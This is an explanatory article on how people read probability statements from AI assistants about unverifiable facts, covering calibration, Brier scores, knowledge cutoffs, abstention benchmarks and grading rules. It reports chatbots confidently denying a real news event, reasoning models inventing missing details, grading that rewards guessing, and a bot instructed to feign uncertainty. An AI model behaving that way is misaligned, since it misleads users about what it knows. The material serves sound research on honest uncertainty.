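# How people read probability statements from AI systems about things the systems cannot check

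## A probability from a system that cannot look

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a language model, a mathematical function that its developer has fitted to a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. People often ask assistants about things the assistant cannot look up, such as who won yesterday's match, what a neighbour earns, or how next year's election will end. The assistant may still reply with a percentage or a hedge such as "probably". The reader then has to work out what the reply means and how far to rely on it.

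A user asks an assistant whether a named official is still in office. The assistant has no search tool or other source of current information. It answers "about 70%."

### Three quantities behind one answer

A language model writes in tokens, or small pieces of text, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a researcher asks the question about the official and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is one measure of the model's *internal confidence*, which is the probability, computed from the model's own outputs, that its answer is right. The user normally doesn't see this figure.

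The user sees the *stated probability*, the number or phrase in the reply. It need not match the internal figure, since the model writes "about 70%" token by token like any other text. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that AI systems mostly convey uncertainty through words such as "likely" or "almost certain" rather than numbers. The *reader's probability* is the one the user holds after reading the reply.

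An assistant's confidence can differ widely from the probability a user infers from its wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's internal confidence that the official is still in office is 0.55, and it writes "probably". The user, who says "probably" about things they are fairly sure of, takes this to mean 0.85. Odds of about 1.2 to 1 have become nearly 6 to 1, even though "probably" is a defensible word for anything above one half and the user has read it in an ordinary way.

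A percentage leaves less room for this but does not prevent it. With the same internal probability of 0.55, the assistant might write "about 70%". A user who thinks chatbots hedge out of habit might then settle on 0.9, and one who distrusts them might settle on 0.5. Errors can also cancel, as when the assistant inflates 0.55 to 70% and a sceptical user discounts it back to 0.55. A researcher who measures only the assistant's internal probability and the user's final estimate can therefore miss both errors.

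*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) makes a similar separation. It scores the model's confidence and people's confidence in the model against the same record of right and wrong answers, and calls the difference between the two errors the calibration gap. This comparison doesn't assume that the model's internal confidence is accurate. If answers with an internal confidence of 0.55 are right only 40% of the time, a user who inferred that 0.55 exactly would still be misled.

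### Answering from training, and what search changes

During training, the developer runs a huge collection of text through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts each next token better. If many documents link the official's name to the office, the model becomes more likely to produce text that links them too. The weights stay fixed after training. When the user asks about the official, the model computes likely next tokens from the question and these weights, adds one token, and repeats, without looking up a record of the official.

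The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for the model of that name, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The gap between the cutoff and a user's question can grow long because people keep using a model after its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page, gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, June 9, 2026 as its release date, and no earlier than June 9, 2027 for its retirement. A user who asks the model about an official in early June 2027 would get an answer based on text about 17 months old.

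The assistant may still have today's date, because developers can include it in the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before each conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) directs the model to answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. The model can then work out how many months have passed, but it has no information about what happened in them.

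A single cutoff date is also a simplification. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from what it calls the effective cutoff, which can differ between sources within the same model. A model might hold one year's version of an encyclopedia and another year's news reports, and a user would find it hard to guess which mattered for the official. The model may also hold information from after its reported cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the firm upper limit, provided the developer does not add newer facts through the system prompt.

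Developers do sometimes add facts that way. The system prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the model would otherwise deny this because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped that statement for version 4.7, whose reliable cutoff was January 2026.

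The cutoff cannot be the full explanation, though. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.6, seven months after the inauguration. Perhaps there was too little recent text to outweigh years of older text, or perhaps the line was left over from earlier models. In the first case, a model can be wrong about who holds an office even when the change came before its cutoff.

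A search tool can let the model base its answer on documents newer than its training data. The model writes a query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the pages it finds to the text from which the model continues. If the ministry's website lists the official, the model can read that page. The page may be out of date or about another person with the same name, or the model may misread it, but the user can open the page too. Without search, the user has no such page to check, and the answer may be wrong because of anything that has happened since the cutoff.

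### Whether a probability is any good

The official is either in office or not, and "about 70%" is compatible with both, so one answer cannot show whether the assistant's percentages are trustworthy. Researchers can judge that from a set of answers, which they check for two separate properties.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to statements that prove true than to those that prove false. Suppose a user asks whether each of ten officials is still in office, and seven are. An assistant that answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated on this set, because 70% of the officials are still in office. But it has no discrimination, because its answers don't help the user tell which three have left.

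A different assistant might give 40% to each of the seven who are in office and 20% to each of the three who have left. It would discriminate perfectly between the two groups but be very badly calibrated. A user who learned this pattern could still tell who is in office by reading 40% as "yes" and 20% as "no". A user couldn't do this with the assistant that gives everyone 70%, because its answers are the same for both groups.

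The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing would give 0.5.

The *Brier score* puts both qualities into a single number. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

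Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For the assistant that answers 70% every time, each of the seven officials still in office contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the three who have left contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Its score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The table adds a calibrated assistant that can partly tell the cases apart.

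| Answers about the ten officials | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | exact | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 40% for the seven in office, 20% for the three who have left | far off | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 100% for five who are all in office, 40% for the other five, of whom two are in office | exact | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Ten questions are enough to explain the terms but far too few to judge an assistant. A fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in ten tosses about one time in six, so an assistant whose 70% answers are right only half the time would get at least seven of ten right just as often.

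Papers do not use the word "calibration" consistently. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses it for knowing the average error rate, and uses "discrimination" for knowing which particular answers are errors. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for ranking right answers above wrong ones, and acknowledges that other work uses it for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The assistant that answers 70% every time is perfectly calibrated in the first paper's sense and not calibrated at all in the second's, so a report that calls a model "well calibrated" without defining the term may mean either.

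The Brier score also measures how much accuracy is lost in the drift from 0.55 to 0.85. If a statement of some kind is true with frequency p and a person holds probability q for it, their expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is uncertainty that the person cannot remove without better information. The second is the added error from holding the wrong number, and it is zero only when q equals p. Suppose the internal 0.55 is accurate for questions like the one about the official. A user who holds 0.55 then has an expected score of about 0.25. A user who reads "probably" in an ordinary way and holds 0.85 adds 0.30² = 0.09, for a score of about 0.34. Someone who never consulted the assistant and held 0.5 for everything would score 0.25, so in this invented case the user who holds 0.85 is worse informed than someone who did not ask.

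### A settled fact

The probabilities for a die about to be rolled describe how such dice behave over many rolls. The question about the official, by contrast, already has a definite answer, which a clerk at the ministry would give without a percentage. If the user turns on web search and asks again, the assistant's figure may rise to 99% or fall to 2%, even though nothing at the ministry has changed, because the assistant now has more information.

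So the 70% describes how strongly the assistant's information supports a statement, not a tendency in the world. That information might include how long officials usually stay in such posts. Philosophers call this kind of probability evidential and distinguish it from physical probability, which applies to dice and radioactive atoms. Both follow the same arithmetic and are written as percentages, so the user can't tell from the form of the answer which kind it is. A user could easily take "about 70%" to mean that the official's position is shaky, when the assistant is unsure only because its text is old.

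The example is also awkward because the user could often find out. Suppose the user wants to address a letter, a wrong name would waste an hour, and checking the ministry's website takes a minute. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the official has left is above one in sixty. Whether the user takes the probability that the official is still in office to be 0.55, 0.70 or 0.85, they should check. A misreading does harm here only if it makes the user more than about 98% confident that the official is still there, or if seeing a number makes the user feel that the question is settled.

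Under Anthropic's published instructions, a model without search that is asked about current officeholders should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search. They don't include giving a probability. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that when the model has no real basis for a name, figure or fact, it should tell the user it doesn't know rather than guess. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions apply to some chats with search turned off, and the company does not publish the versions for other chats. An assistant following these instructions would probably not volunteer "about 70%", though it might well give a number if a user pressed for one.

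Referring the user to a search engine works for the question about the official because the answer is on a public page. No such page exists for a neighbour's salary or next year's election, and a user who has to decide today may have little to go on besides the assistant's number. Whether that number is 0.55 or 0.85 can then change what the user does.

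## Kinds of inaccessible information and what an estimate can rest on

A model that cannot look up a fact may still have evidence about it. Often this is a *base rate*, how often statements of the same kind prove true, such as the share of officials who keep their posts for another year. The model may also be able to use a trend in its training text or a clue in the user's wording. How much this evidence can support an estimate depends on the kind of fact the user wants.

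### Five cases

Suppose a user asks who won last night's cup match. The match was settled after the model's training cutoff, and a search would return the result. Without search, the model is like someone predicting the match months in advance. Its training text may show that the home side used to win 60% of its home games, but not that the side's best striker left in the summer. About 60% is then a reasonable estimate, and further reasoning will not improve it much.

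Old text is a much better guide to some current states, such as weather, than to others, such as prices. If it has rained on 30% of June days in a city over the past few decades, 30% is a fair estimate for a June day there whether the training data ended last month or two years ago. A share price has no such stable frequency, so the natural starting point is the last price in the training text, which becomes a worse guide every month. If the price typically moves by 30% in a year and its movements are independent from one period to the next, the typical movement over 18 months is 30% × √1.5, or about 37%. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a reply gives only the old price to the penny.

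Most private facts about a user never appeared in the training text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of test questions that includes many a model should not answer definitively, has an example in which a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A dose based on the average dog's weight would be wrong for most dogs, since at that rate a 40 kg dog gets eight times as much as a 5 kg dog. The model can ask for the weight, since the owner can weigh the dog. A neighbour's salary is harder because the user doesn't know it either. If the user mentions the neighbour's job and town, the model can estimate a range from typical pay for that job there, but it can't narrow the range much further.

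Nobody can look up the result of a future event such as next year's election, but a human forecaster can read this week's polls. This puts the model at a disadvantage, which search reduces. A model can also mistake a past event for a future one. In text from April 2026, the November 2026 election is still to come, so a model that overlooks today's date may offer a forecast to a user who asks in December and wants the result.

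Some questions have no determinate answer. Whether a city is a better place to live than a village depends on who is asking, so nobody can score an answer of "70%" against an outcome. The model may have read that 70% of people in some survey preferred cities, but that answers a question about the survey. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish subjective questions like this from questions that nobody has answered yet. Whether there is life on one of Jupiter's moons is unknown but has a definite answer, so a probability makes sense even if nobody can check it for decades. A vague question such as "Will the economy do well next year?" can sometimes become a proper forecast, in this case once the user defines "well" as growth above 2%.

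### The official after eighteen months

The question about the official concerns a current state that some event since the cutoff may have changed. Suppose that 20% of officials of this kind leave their posts each year, and that the model's information is 18 months old. The chance that an official is still there is 0.8 after one year and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after two. After a year and a half it is

0.8^1.5 ≈ 0.72

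This is close to the assistant's "about 70%", although a model can produce that number without doing the calculation. The formula assumes that officials are equally likely to leave at any time. The result also depends on which officials are used for comparison. Different groups could justify a yearly turnover of 10%, which would give 0.85, or 30%, which would give 0.59.

Turnover is often not steady. If officials of this kind leave almost only when the government changes, the probability that one is still in office is close to 1 if there has been no election in those 18 months and close to 0 if the governing party has lost one, so the average rate is wrong in both cases. The model may be able to do a little better, because many countries fix their election dates in advance, so the training text can include the election calendar for months after the cutoff.

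The exponent depends on the date the model uses as today's. If that date is only six months after its cutoff, the same formula gives 0.89, and if it is the cutoff itself, the formula gives 1. An error of a few weeks hardly matters, since each month lowers the figure by only about 2%. The start of the interval can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues' work on effective cutoffs implies that the text about a given official may stop well before the reported cutoff. If it stops a year earlier, the information is 30 months old and the chance falls to 0.57.

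The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. A user who asks whether someone is "still" in office may have heard a rumour. Suppose, as an invented figure, that people are three times as likely to ask this about an official who has left as about one who has not. Bayes' rule then divides the odds that the official remains by three, from about 2.5 to 1 to 0.84 to 1, which is a probability of 0.46. Asking who replaced the official presupposes the departure. If people were 20 times as likely to ask that about an official who has left, the probability would drop to 0.11.

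In practice the ratio is hard to know, because someone who only wants to address a letter may also write "still". If the assistant does adjust for the wording, the user may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the user asks because of a rumour, and the assistant lowers its answer from 72% to 46% because of the wording. The user, who does not know that the 46% already reflects the rumour, may adjust again by the same factor and end up at 22%.

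### What each reply gives the user

The assistant can reply in several ways besides giving a percentage. The table compares them by Brier score, the squared-error measure from the previous section, when the true chance that the official remains is 0.72. Lower scores are better.

| Reply | What the user gets | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial: "Nothing has changed. The official is still in office." | Old information presented as current | 0.28 if the user believes it fully |
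| Refusal: "I can't answer that." | Nothing about the official | 0.25 if the user then holds 0.5 |
| Disclaimer: "In office at my last update, which may be out of date." | The old fact and a warning | 0.20 if the user works out 0.72; 0.28 if the user ignores the warning |
| Best guess: "About 72%." | An estimate, usually without its grounds | 0.20 if the user adopts it |
| Search | A current page that the user can open | Close to 0 if the page is right |

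The disclaimer can be as useful as the percentage, but only to a user who has some idea of how often such posts change hands. The flat denial scores worse than the refusal, even though the denial is correct 72% of the time, because the measure heavily penalises complete certainty when it is wrong. How disclaimers affect what people believe is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

When the answer is on a public page, search is a far better basis for an estimate than the others. So for settled events and most current states, the quality of an estimate depends heavily on whether the assistant uses its search tool.

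### The Maduro test

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, put a question about the capture to the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to Perplexity, an AI search service. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces part of the magazine's account.

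ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user had mixed up real events that people describe misleadingly online. Perplexity rejected the premise of the question and attributed any such claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude cited its cutoff, then searched. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes the result as a list of ten news sources and a four-paragraph summary of the morning's events, with a link after nearly every sentence. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes that Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong either.

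*Wired* called the false replies "expected behavior" because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) calls the failure a product defect, because the companies advertise up-to-date answers. It reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and that it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the article attributes the false replies to the automatic routing that decides when to search. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes time and money.

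The second trial alone doesn't show that a search would have worked on the morning of January 3, because there was far more news to find by January 5. But Claude found the reports during the original test, which shows that a search would have worked then. The routing explanation therefore looks right, at least for ChatGPT. A Perplexity spokesperson gave *Wired* a related reason, that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the model may then have used less computation and relied on old data.

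Even without search, the flat denial had little support. Perplexity's reply shows that the question presupposed the capture, and people rarely ask about an invasion that nobody has reported. Suppose that text from before September 2024 justified a 1 in 1,000 chance that the United States would capture Maduro within about 15 months. That probability rises to about 9% if people are 100 times as likely to ask such a question when the event has happened, and to about 67% if they are 2,000 times as likely. The ratio is hard to estimate because people also test chatbots with false premises, but neither probability is anywhere near low enough to justify "That didn't happen".

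Perplexity's answer included the words "as of late 2025", which are easy to miss in the middle of a confident denial. CJR accepts that the date made the answer technically accurate, but still objects because the rest of the reply implied that somebody had misled the user.

The test consisted of one question to the free versions of January 2026, so it cannot show how often those chatbots fail or how their successors behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a later update to its written guidance, dated August 18, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

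### How often models decline to answer

AbstentionBench is a broader measurement, but it covers older models. Kirichenko and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with ordinary questions that a model should answer. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six scenarios: subjective questions, unanswered questions, questions with a false premise, questions whose context lacks a key detail, questions whose intent is unclear, and "stale" questions, for which the answer in the training data may be out of date.

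The team gave the questions to 20 language models and used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply was an abstention. In a check, the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unanswered questions to almost zero on a medical set. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones from the same family.

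The result that drew most attention concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The team compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on mathematics and science questions, where the extra training was meant to help. In one example, s1 invented a missing detail in a mathematics problem and then solved the problem.

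The team also varied the limit on how much s1.1 could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, it got more answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written steps often expressed doubt that the final answer left out, so a user who read only the answer would miss it. The team suspects that training rewards confident, definite replies.

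This evidence is fairly strong for those two models, since each comparison held the underlying model constant. It is weaker for reasoning models in general, because changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model, gave mixed results. The models are also old. GPT-4o, which had one of the two best averages, left ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes. A new test is needed before assuming that the drop is the same size in current models.

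The benchmark's treatment of stale questions also makes its recall scores hard to interpret. For FreshQA, a dataset of questions whose answers change over time, the team counts a question as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the most recent model cutoff. If the questions are about ten officials, seven of them still in office, the ideal model would answer definitely about those seven and abstain on the three who have left. A model without search can't tell which three have left. If it hedges about all ten, it gets full recall, but only three of its ten abstentions count as appropriate. Low recall on such questions may therefore partly reflect changes that no model could know about, and high recall may come from hedging about everything.

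The team's definition of abstention is also broad, covering "I don't know" as well as replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of a question. A reply such as "about 70%, though my information is old" would probably count as an abstention. The benchmark can therefore show how often models give a definite answer when they should not, but not whether a refusal or a percentage serves the user better.

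In the study, a system prompt describing when a model should not answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions. The team doubts that this fixes the underlying weakness, but developers can add such a prompt quickly. Anthropic's published instruction to flag old information about officeholders works in the same way.

### What developers ask of an unsure model

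OpenAI publishes its intended rules of behaviour in the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version centred on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

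In the version from a year earlier, which describes the duty in more detail, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. It also treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. A model with 18-month-old information seems to break that rule if it answers the question about the official with a bare "yes". A disclaimer and a percentage would both satisfy the rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The same document recommends casual conversation for matters of taste and relevant context without a verdict for most moral questions.

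Developers who built products on the model could override the honesty rule with explicit instructions. In one of the document's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the chatbot replies "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", and OpenAI marks this as the correct behaviour. The reply comes from the company's instruction, so a reader can't assume that "I'm not sure" reflects how much evidence the model has.

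Anthropic's main document for its Claude models is a constitution from January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in the Model Spec. Anthropic's concrete directions for old information are in its system prompts, and they amount to the disclaimer in the table above.

Documents like these set targets that models may not yet meet. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A reader therefore can't assume that a confident reply rests on good evidence just because the rules require models to be open about doubt.

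### Abstaining or guessing

The case for abstaining is clearest when the user has a better source close by, such as scales for the dog's owner or a search engine for the football fan. A guess may stop them from using it. A guess can also make the assistant seem to know more than it does. The 72% for the official is based only on a turnover rate and a length of time, but a user may well assume that the assistant knows something specific about that person. CJR goes further and says confident errors may persuade users that someone has manipulated them.

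Abstaining, however, discards information, because "I can't know that" is equally true whether the evidence supports 55% or 99%. An assistant that abstained whenever the answer might have changed would also answer almost no questions. Even its knowledge of the capital of France comes from before the cutoff, but users still want it to answer that question because capitals rarely change. That reasoning uses a base rate, so an assistant that abstains sensibly must already have something like a probability, whether or not it tells the user.

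It also needs a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth −c, and an abstention is worth 0. Answering with probability p of being right is then worth p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the assistant should tell the user that the official is still in office. If c is 3, the threshold is 0.75 and it should abstain. A person settling a pub argument and a person serving a legal notice may send the same question, and the assistant usually can't tell which of them is asking.

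A stated probability lets each user apply their own threshold. That seems the best argument for giving one, and it is strongest for future events and other people's private affairs, which neither a search nor a question to the user would settle. A probability is more useful if the assistant also gives the grounds for it, for instance "about 70%, because roughly a fifth of such officials leave each year and my information is 18 months old". A user who knows that there has just been an election can then see that the estimate doesn't account for it.

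## How a language model arrives at a stated probability

Researchers can get a probability from a model in at least five ways, and the results often differ for the same answer.

### Five ways to get a probability

A researcher who wants to know how confident the model is that the official is still in office can allow only "yes" or "no" and read the *token probability* of each, as described in the first section. This suits multiple-choice questions, but in a free reply the probability of "yes" is split among many wordings. The method also works less well for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread along the written reasoning, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). By the time such a model reaches its final answer, the preceding text has usually determined it, so the chosen option gets a probability close to 1.

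When a model answers in free text, a researcher can show it the question with the answer "yes", ask whether that answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". Researchers call this measure P(True).

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. They can differ because a model normally picks its tokens partly at random. If a researcher asks in ten separate conversations and the model answers seven times that the official is in office, the agreement is 0.7. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model has that knowledge, because ten identical replies may all rest on the same outdated text.

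The researcher can also simply ask for a percentage, or look for a hedge such as "probably" in the prose.

| Method | Who normally sees the result |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities over answer options | Researchers and developers with access to the model's probabilities |
| P(True) | The same people |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Anyone who repeats the question in new conversations, which few users do |
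| A percentage in the reply | The user, mostly after asking for one |
| A hedge in the prose | The user, if the model includes one |

Outside researchers, like users, often cannot see a model's internal probabilities. Kumaran notes that for many widely used models, reported confidence is therefore the only measure available. Chatbots may also hedge rarely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Columbia Journalism Review* test from March 2025 in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

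The form of the reply can change how much certainty a model expresses, even when the evidence stays the same. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, puzzles in which logic determines what can be concluded. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so the model should not be certain that it is in the blue one. Across 300 such cases, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, and 27% of the time when it could answer "I don't know". When it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of cases.

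The team also found 20 features inside the model that make it more likely to use words like "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the word format but only 1 of the 241 errors in the numeric format. The study tested only one small model, so the percentages may not hold for others. But a user who asks for a number because it seems more exact than "probably" may get the less reliable answer.

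### Calibration before and after tuning

The first stage of training gives a model good reason to be calibrated. Developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a certain kind of text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and the model gives "yes" probability q, the average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

and this is smallest when q is 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the point more generally. If scaling a model's confident predictions up or down would lower its penalty, then training has not yet reached a minimum. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward preferred outputs, and worse calibration afterwards.

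This kind of calibration concerns how texts like the training text continue, so it does not account for the official's resignation last month. A calibrated model can also state falsehoods without qualification. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, and picks between them at random in those proportions, it will write a bare "no" 45% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors are unavoidable for a calibrated model at this stage. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out.

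Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after this tuning: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). It reports their *expected calibration error* on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To compute this error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

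The mean error rose from about 0.06 in the untuned models to 0.22 in the tuned models in chat format, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The chat format accounted for less than 0.03 of the increase in error, so tuning caused most of it. An ordinary user therefore gets a more accurate model whose token probabilities are a worse guide to its accuracy.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

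Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores an average of p points by answering and none by abstaining. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if p is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

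A penalty for errors creates a threshold, as the previous section explained. To put it at a chosen value t, a test can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table applies this to the official, with a 0.72 chance that "still in office" is right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better reply |
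|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.12 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |

Most tests use the first row. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It scores 6,000 factual questions on an index from −100 to 100, where a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. That amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

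*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, includes a comparison that shows how much the grading rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini first.

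The same team then tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised every score. The team recommends that tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess if wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain otherwise. The four models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than always replying "I don't know".

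The derivation is sound, and the experiment shows that the usual scores penalise caution. Neither directly shows how much of the overconfidence in commercial assistants comes from this incentive, since the team did not train models under different grading rules. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models abstain less, which at least fits the explanation. The proposed remedy depends on someone stating the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely do.

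Right-or-wrong grading also gives a model no reward for stating an accurate percentage. If a grader checks only whether the answer is correct, "yes, about 55%" and "yes, about 99%" earn the same point.

### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the number to the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

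reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the best number to report is the true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. The table shows the expected reward for the question about the official when the chance of "yes" is 0.55.

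| Answer and stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes", 55% | 0.30 |
| "Yes", 70% | 0.28 |
| "Yes", 85% | 0.21 |
| "Yes", 100% | 0.10 |
| "No", 45% | 0.20 |
| A nonsense answer, 0% | 0 |

The last row shows that this reward discourages a model from giving answers that are certain to be wrong and attaching 0% to them, even though that would make it perfectly calibrated. Not every scoring rule that favours honest numbers does this. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an honest "yes, 55%" would earn about 0.55 − 0.69 = −0.14 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would still earn 0, so the model would do better to give the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with rules that, like the Brier score, have a bounded penalty.

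The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. They trained an otherwise similar model with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

| Results on HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier term |
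|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |

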